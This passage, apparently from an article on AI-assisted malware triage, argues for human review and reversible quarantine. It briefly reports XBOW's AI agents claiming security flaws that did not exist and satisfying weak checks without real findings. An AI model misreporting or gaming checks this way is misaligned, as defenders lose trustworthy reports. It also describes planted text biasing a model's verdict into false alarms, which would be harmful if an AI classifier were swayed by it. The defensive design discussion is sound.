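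One reason for human review is that an automatic block repeats a mistaken verdict on every computer that has the file, possibly within minutes, whereas an analyst who misjudges a file makes one mistake. Another is that attackers can influence the model. The LOTUSLITE file Microsoft describes contained the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which includes the name of a known espionage group, and Microsoft warns that such a string could bias a model's verdict. An attacker who found text that reliably causes false alarms could insert it into a popular program so that the defenders' system blocks it. Some verdicts also depend on facts outside the file, which code analysis cannot supply.

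Much of this conflict disappears when the automatic action is local and easy to undo. Quarantining a rare, unsigned file on one computer while an analyst looks at it keeps most of the speed and does little harm if the verdict is wrong. Blocking a file everywhere should require stronger evidence, some of it from outside the model. Dolan-Gavitt's company, XBOW, had a similar problem with AI agents that reported security flaws that did not exist. It stopped asking models whether a finding was real and now requires the agent to supply evidence that ordinary code can check. For example, the team hides a random string where no attacker should be able to read it, and if the agent returns the string, the flaw is real.

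A team could check some malware claims the same way. If a report calls a file ransomware, the team can run it in a sandbox with decoy documents and see whether it encrypts them. For a claim of password theft, they can plant a fake password and see whether it leaves the machine. Like any sandbox run, these checks can confirm behaviour but not intent, and they will miss malware that stays dormant. The checking code also needs testing, because XBOW's agents found ways to satisfy badly written checks without finding a real flaw.

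With these safeguards, a team could allow automatic blocking everywhere if four conditions hold. In the trial on live files, the lower end of the interval for precision must be above the threshold. A check outside the model must have confirmed the behaviour on which the verdict depends. The file must be neither widespread nor validly signed by a known vendor. Someone must be able to reverse the block quickly, and the team must count every reversal as a false alarm in its next estimate of precision. When the provider changes the model, the team would go back to quarantining files until a new trial has finished.
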